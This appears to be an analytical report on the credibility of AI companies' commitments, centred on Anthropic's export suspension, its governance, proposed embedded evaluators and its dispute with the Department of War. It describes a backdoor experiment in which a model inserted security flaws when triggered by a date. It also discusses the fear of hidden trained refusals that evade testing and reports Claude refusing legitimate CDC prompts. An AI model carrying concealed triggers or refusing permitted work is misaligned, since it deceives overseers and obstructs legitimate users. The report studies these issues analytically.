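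The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert), and access was back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In return, Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more widely with the government (MeriTalk, 2026, *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*). A rival might care more about this settlement than about the suspension, because the settlement brought Anthropic closer to its own government.

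Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In August the administration reportedly completed a framework for advanced models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. A foreign government can't easily judge what an American company is free to promise when the rules are secret.

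Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance of being dominated, and a company's promise would remove that danger if the company kept it and the state did not override it. If the rival is 90% sure the company will keep its promise and thinks there is a 50% chance that the state will intervene, the promise has a 45% chance of working. The danger falls to 16.5%, and the rival waits. If the rival instead puts the chance of intervention at 70%, the danger falls only to about 22%, and the rival attacks.

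More encouragingly, the June order shows that Washington can make a leading developer withdraw a product within hours, which is some evidence that it could keep a promise about its companies. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. Nor does it show what happens when a state wants to use a model in ways the company forbids, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

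### Who can bind the company?

A chief executive who makes a promise may not be there to keep it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but could not make the decision last. He returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

Anthropic's structure is unusually well documented because the company filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. American law makes companies liable for materially false statements in such filings, so they are better evidence of who controls a company than an executive's essay. Fortune's report on the filing describes a division of power among several groups:

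| Who | Power over Anthropic | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock | Elects a majority of the board | An amendment to its powers, which otherwise have no end date |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, through a single share | Fewer than three of them remaining in the company that holds the share for 90 days |
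| Public shareholders | Almost none | Not applicable |

A rival that wanted a lasting promise from Anthropic should therefore ask the board to adopt it, and the trust and the founders to support it. Amodei's signature would show only that the current chief executive agreed. If the board, the trust and the founders each had an independent 90% chance of standing by the promise, and any one of them could end it, it would have a 73% chance of lasting.

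Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to keep a costly promise, and they cannot easily force it to abandon one. This structure also makes a fall in the share price a weaker penalty for breaking a promise, because the investors it would hurt have almost no say. The founders do have a say, but each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control. A rival would have to rely more on the founders' concern for their reputation and for the company's mission, and neither they nor the investors can cancel an order from the Commerce Department.

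### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* takes pacing to mean controlling when AI systems above a certain level of ability are developed within a country or internationally. Competition discourages each company and each country from slowing down alone, so the signatories wanted governments to be able to arrange a slowdown, though they did not call for one at that point.

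The letter is good evidence that employees at the companies are worried. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 546 people at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its DeepMind laboratory (1.9%) had signed by the first evening. The total later reached 1,224. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

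The letter is weaker evidence that anyone would expose a broken promise. About 4% of the staff at those three companies had signed it. The same share of a team of 287, the number of named contributors to GPT-4, would be 11 or 12 people. But signing a letter that one's employer supports is easy, while telling a foreign government about a secret project could be a crime.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, thinks Amodei's and Altman's companies could slow AI development without help because they lead the field. He told the two men to "go ahead" in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces. The companies also have commercial reasons to slow down, since customers want predictable models and a damaging cyberattack could bring enormous compensation claims.

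Sacks is right that a company can slow its own work. Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future ones. But as in the prisoner's dilemma, each of two leading companies may do better by continuing, whether or not the other slows down. Agreeing to slow down together might break competition law. Sacks dismisses that concern, while Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support.

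Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. If each company had an independent 95% chance of keeping its word, there would be a 26% chance that at least one did not. Amodei welcomed the accord but argues that a single company breaking such commitments could endanger the public.

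### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Amodei's November plan would replace voluntary promises with law. It has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
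- The government could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety.

Embedded evaluators matter most for making a promise checkable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that they could see whether a company was following the training and safety practices it described, and could report incidents. Outsiders could hardly tell whether a company was observing a waiting period, but someone with access to its systems could see whether researchers had begun using the new model on day 10. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that the evaluators have had less access than employees, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Arms inspectors faced the same conflict between verification and secrecy.

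AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues in more detail that rules large companies can afford may crush small ones, and that the evaluators have ties to Anthropic. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, says it takes no money from AI companies, but some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, where his wife is president. Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.

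The charge is stronger against the evaluators than against the rules. The framework Anthropic proposed in June would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Most start-ups would be exempt, but not those that became serious competitors. The critics have interests too. Sacks's venture firm holds stakes in SpaceX and many AI start-ups, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. But an evaluator that earns $200 million a year from one client still has an obvious reason not to upset it.

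A foreign rival has less reason to care whether Anthropic profits from the rules. If slowing down is good for business, a slowdown is little evidence of the company's goodwill, but it is more likely to last. The rival has more reason to worry about the plan's purpose. Amodei also wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off China's remote access to data centres, so that the United States can keep its lead while it takes more care. Chinese state media have noticed, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Global Times' complaint about "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Even if an evaluator truthfully reported that a company had followed every rule in this plan, the company could still be building the advantage that China fears.

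The White House accord lets companies work with their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. If Washington chose or licensed the evaluators instead, they would depend less on the companies but more on the government whose restraint the rival doubts. That government could withdraw their licences or classify their findings.

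Such evaluators would be more believable when they reported a problem than when they did not. In the earlier inspection example, a clean result lowered the rival's suspicion from 30% to about 8%. If the evaluators were just as accurate but the state suppressed half their alarms, their silence would lower it only to 21%, and the rival would still attack. Any alarm that became public would be as convincing as before.

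The rival could trust a team more if it included people the rival had chosen, or experts from a country both sides trusted. The team could investigate only a narrow question, such as whether a training run had exceeded an agreed size, because giving it the access an employee has would reveal far too much to a rival government. But the June order barred every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, including those the company employed. Anthropic would have needed Washington's permission to keep a promise to let Chinese evaluators test those models.

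## Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of War had a dispute over two limits on the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but could not check whether the department complied. The department feared that Claude would refuse an order or that Anthropic would hide new limits in it, and doubted that its own tests would reveal such limits. One federal court has since ruled for Anthropic and another for the department.

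### What Anthropic could not see

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the department used a special version, Claude Gov, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The fullest public account of this arrangement is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but always included the two bans.

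Lin found that the policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically, read the department's prompts or directly see how the department used the model. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes interrupt it, but Claude Gov had only a monitor that scored prompts for risk. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

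Anthropic would therefore probably have learned of a breach only from a leak, a contractor or the department. If the penalty for a breach were 120, as in the earlier example, and Anthropic discovered only 5% of breaches, the expected penalty would be 6, which would deter almost nobody.

The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic replied that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The department's terms would have been no easier to check, since Anthropic could not have seen unlawful uses either.

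### What the department could not rule out

Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, described the department's fears in a four-page memo on 2 March. The most alarming was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, and the department decides when to install it. The government's lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

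They still claimed, more narrowly, that Anthropic might secretly train a limit into a future model. The department and cloud companies test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and Anthropic does not supervise the tests. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that this testing was inadequate. The government's lawyers had argued at a July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

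A 2024 experiment lends some support to the lawyers' argument. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and testers who never gave the year as 2024 would have missed it.

Suppose the department thinks there is a 25% chance that a model contains a hidden limit, and will drop the supplier if its estimate is still above 20% after testing. If its tests would catch 80% of hidden limits and wrongly flag 5% of honest models, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 7%, and the department keeps the supplier. If the tests would catch only 20% of limits that a skilled developer had hidden on purpose, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 22%, and the department drops the supplier.

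But a department that started with a suspicion of 5% would keep the supplier even if its tests were useless. The two sides disagreed mainly about that starting figure. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with operations or planned to. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic rested on distrust of the company.

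A more ordinary problem arose in 2025, when Claude openly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to resolve it. The refusals show that trained limits can obstruct a legitimate government user, but they are not evidence that Anthropic hides those limits.

### The disputed "approval role"

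Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

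Both descriptions of the meeting could be accurate. Anthropic could see the call as a concession, because it made an absolute ban flexible. But a commander under missile attack cannot wait for a company to respond, so the department had reason to see the call as giving Anthropic a veto during an attack.

Another incident made the department more suspicious. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that an Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael took the question as a challenge to the operation. Before the department acted against the company, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection. Anthropic would have had less need to ask a vendor if it could have seen how the military used Claude. The department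 would also have had less reason to worry about the question if it could have tested the model for hidden limits.

### Who could make a deal?

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two bans. From 4 December, Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, Michael probably could not have accepted either ban without Hegseth's consent.

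Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

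Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. This tied his hands, because a later retreat would have embarrassed him. It was also a costly signal, because it put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A company that cared little about the two bans would probably not have risked so much for them.

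At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and others. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade every company that does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave him the power to impose this ban. But few companies would risk their military contracts to test Hegseth's authority, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it with concerns.

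Michael's memo followed on 2 March. The department's regulations assign such risk assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said his office had taken over the task for AI. Michael therefore wrote the case for excluding Anthropic while also negotiating with it. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and that he was "running out of time". Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

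Lin treated the email as evidence that the stated reasons for the designation were a pretext. A more charitable explanation is that the department saw the contract terms as the danger, which a new contract would have removed. That is hard to reconcile with the government's lawyers telling her that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If that was the department's concern, no promise from Anthropic could have satisfied the department.

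Amodei could not tell whether a deal with Michael would hold. Suppose he was 90% sure that Michael was sincere, and thought Hegseth would then have a 50% chance of withdrawing the designation and Trump a 60% chance of reversing his order if Hegseth did. On those estimates, the deal had a 27% chance of ending the dispute. Amodei could have tested Michael's authority by first asking for a small act, such as a one-week suspension of the designation.

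### Two rulings under two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in different courts. The second ruling, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went against Anthropic two to one.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
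| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Covert sabotage or subversion | Also "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product, whatever the motive |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Yes, it received prompt notice and could contest the decision |
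| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Exclusion from the department's supply chain upheld |

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the D.C. Circuit's majority, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse tasks. RedState quotes him as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk, although he did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as adding that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

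This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its policy technically, because the two judges were describing different stages. Anthropic can shape a model before delivery but has no control over it afterwards. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had abandoned its claim about deployed models, and that the majority relied instead on Anthropic's training of Claude and its ability to supply new versions.

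The courts also read the timing differently. In an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing military business, and that the department acted only when negotiations failed. Lin pointed out that the two bans had also been in place for years, and that the department acted the day after Amodei publicly criticised it. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei both refused the contract and criticised the department, so the dates alone cannot show which provoked the response.

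Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues instead that a company may decline the government's business but should not become part of military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations".

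The institute is right that the military needs to know what its equipment will do. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so the majority's reasoning could apply to all of them. That reasoning would also apply to the proposal that American AI systems refuse to help dominate other countries. A developer that built such a refusal into its models to reassure a foreign rival would give its own government grounds to exclude it.

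For now, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling blocks the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

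### OpenAI's agreement with the department

Hours after Trump's order of 27 February, OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the department's classified systems. It published extracts from the contract the next day, and added stricter wording on surveillance in early March after criticism. OpenAI named much the same limits as Anthropic, but its contract allows the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes". The main protections, as OpenAI described them, were:

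| Protection | What it rests on | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | Contract | The department writes its own policy, which calls for "appropriate" human judgment and not for approval of every strike |
| The department will not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans | Contract | Somebody has to discover the surveillance and show that it was intentional |
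| The models run only in the cloud, not on weapons or other devices | Technical control | A model in the cloud could still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere |
| OpenAI runs its own safety software, including classifiers that it can update | Technical control | A classifier may see a request without knowing its purpose |
| OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the department | Access to people | They may see only what the department shows them |

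OpenAI argued that these layers made its agreement safer than Anthropic's, and its head of national security partnerships said that how a model is deployed matters more than the wording of a contract. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and wrote that much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it was lies, as Lin's order records. He later apologised for the memo's tone. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to qualifiers such as "intentionally", because agencies often describe the data they gather on Americans as incidental.

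OpenAI has a better argument than its critics about visibility, since a company that runs its own classifiers can see at least some of what Anthropic could not. But the critics are more persuasive about the contract, because permission for all lawful purposes gives OpenAI little ground to object to a lawful use it dislikes. If the classifiers blocked a use that the contract allowed, OpenAI would have to permit it or risk the treatment that Anthropic received.

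The agreement also makes the department's case against Anthropic harder to understand. A developer that can update its classifiers has more power over a model in use than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. If the department accepted OpenAI having that power, its main objection to Anthropic was probably not technical. It may have cared more about who decides which uses are allowed, or it may have trusted OpenAI more.

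### Terms that both sides could have checked

The two bans would first have needed definitions that an inspector could apply. People can disagree about what counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", but an inspector can check a log to see whether a named officer approved a target before Claude sent a command to fire. A surveillance ban could require a warrant number for any search that covered more than a set number of Americans.

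Anthropic also needed evidence of how the department used Claude, and Claude Gov's monitor already produced some. The department could have stored the prompts and risk scores in a log that nobody could alter, perhaps using confidential computing. A security-cleared inspector accepted by both sides could then have examined a sample and told Anthropic only whether the department had kept the terms. As with counting chips, a random sample of 300 sessions would almost certainly include a breach if 1% of sessions broke the terms, but the chance would fall to 3% if only one in 10,000 did. The inspector would therefore also have to check the sessions with the highest risk scores. None of this would detect a breach on a system the department had left out of the log.

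The department needed a complete list of the tasks that Anthropic had trained Claude Gov to refuse, and a way to confirm that the model it installed was the one it had tested. It could have confirmed the match with a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. Anthropic could not have proved that the list was complete, because nobody can yet search a large model for every hidden trigger. But the department could have kept an older, well-tested version ready in case a new one refused an order.

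The contract could have let a named official suspend a ban in an emergency without phoning Anthropic, and required that official to tell the inspector within, say, 24 hours. Anthropic would have had no veto, and the department could not have concealed the exception without breaking the contract. Because of the order of 9 January, Hegseth himself would have had to sign. A notice period before any sanction would have protected Anthropic from a repeat of 27 February.

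Even a contract like this would have done little to reassure a foreign rival. The bans never covered attacks on other states, so the department could have used Claude to plan one as long as people chose the targets. The department could also have changed suppliers, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others. Suppose the rival in the running example sees a 25% chance of domination. A wider ban by Anthropic would halve that chance if the military had to obey it. But if the rival is 90% sure that the department would switch to another company's models, the chance falls only to about 24%, and the rival attacks.
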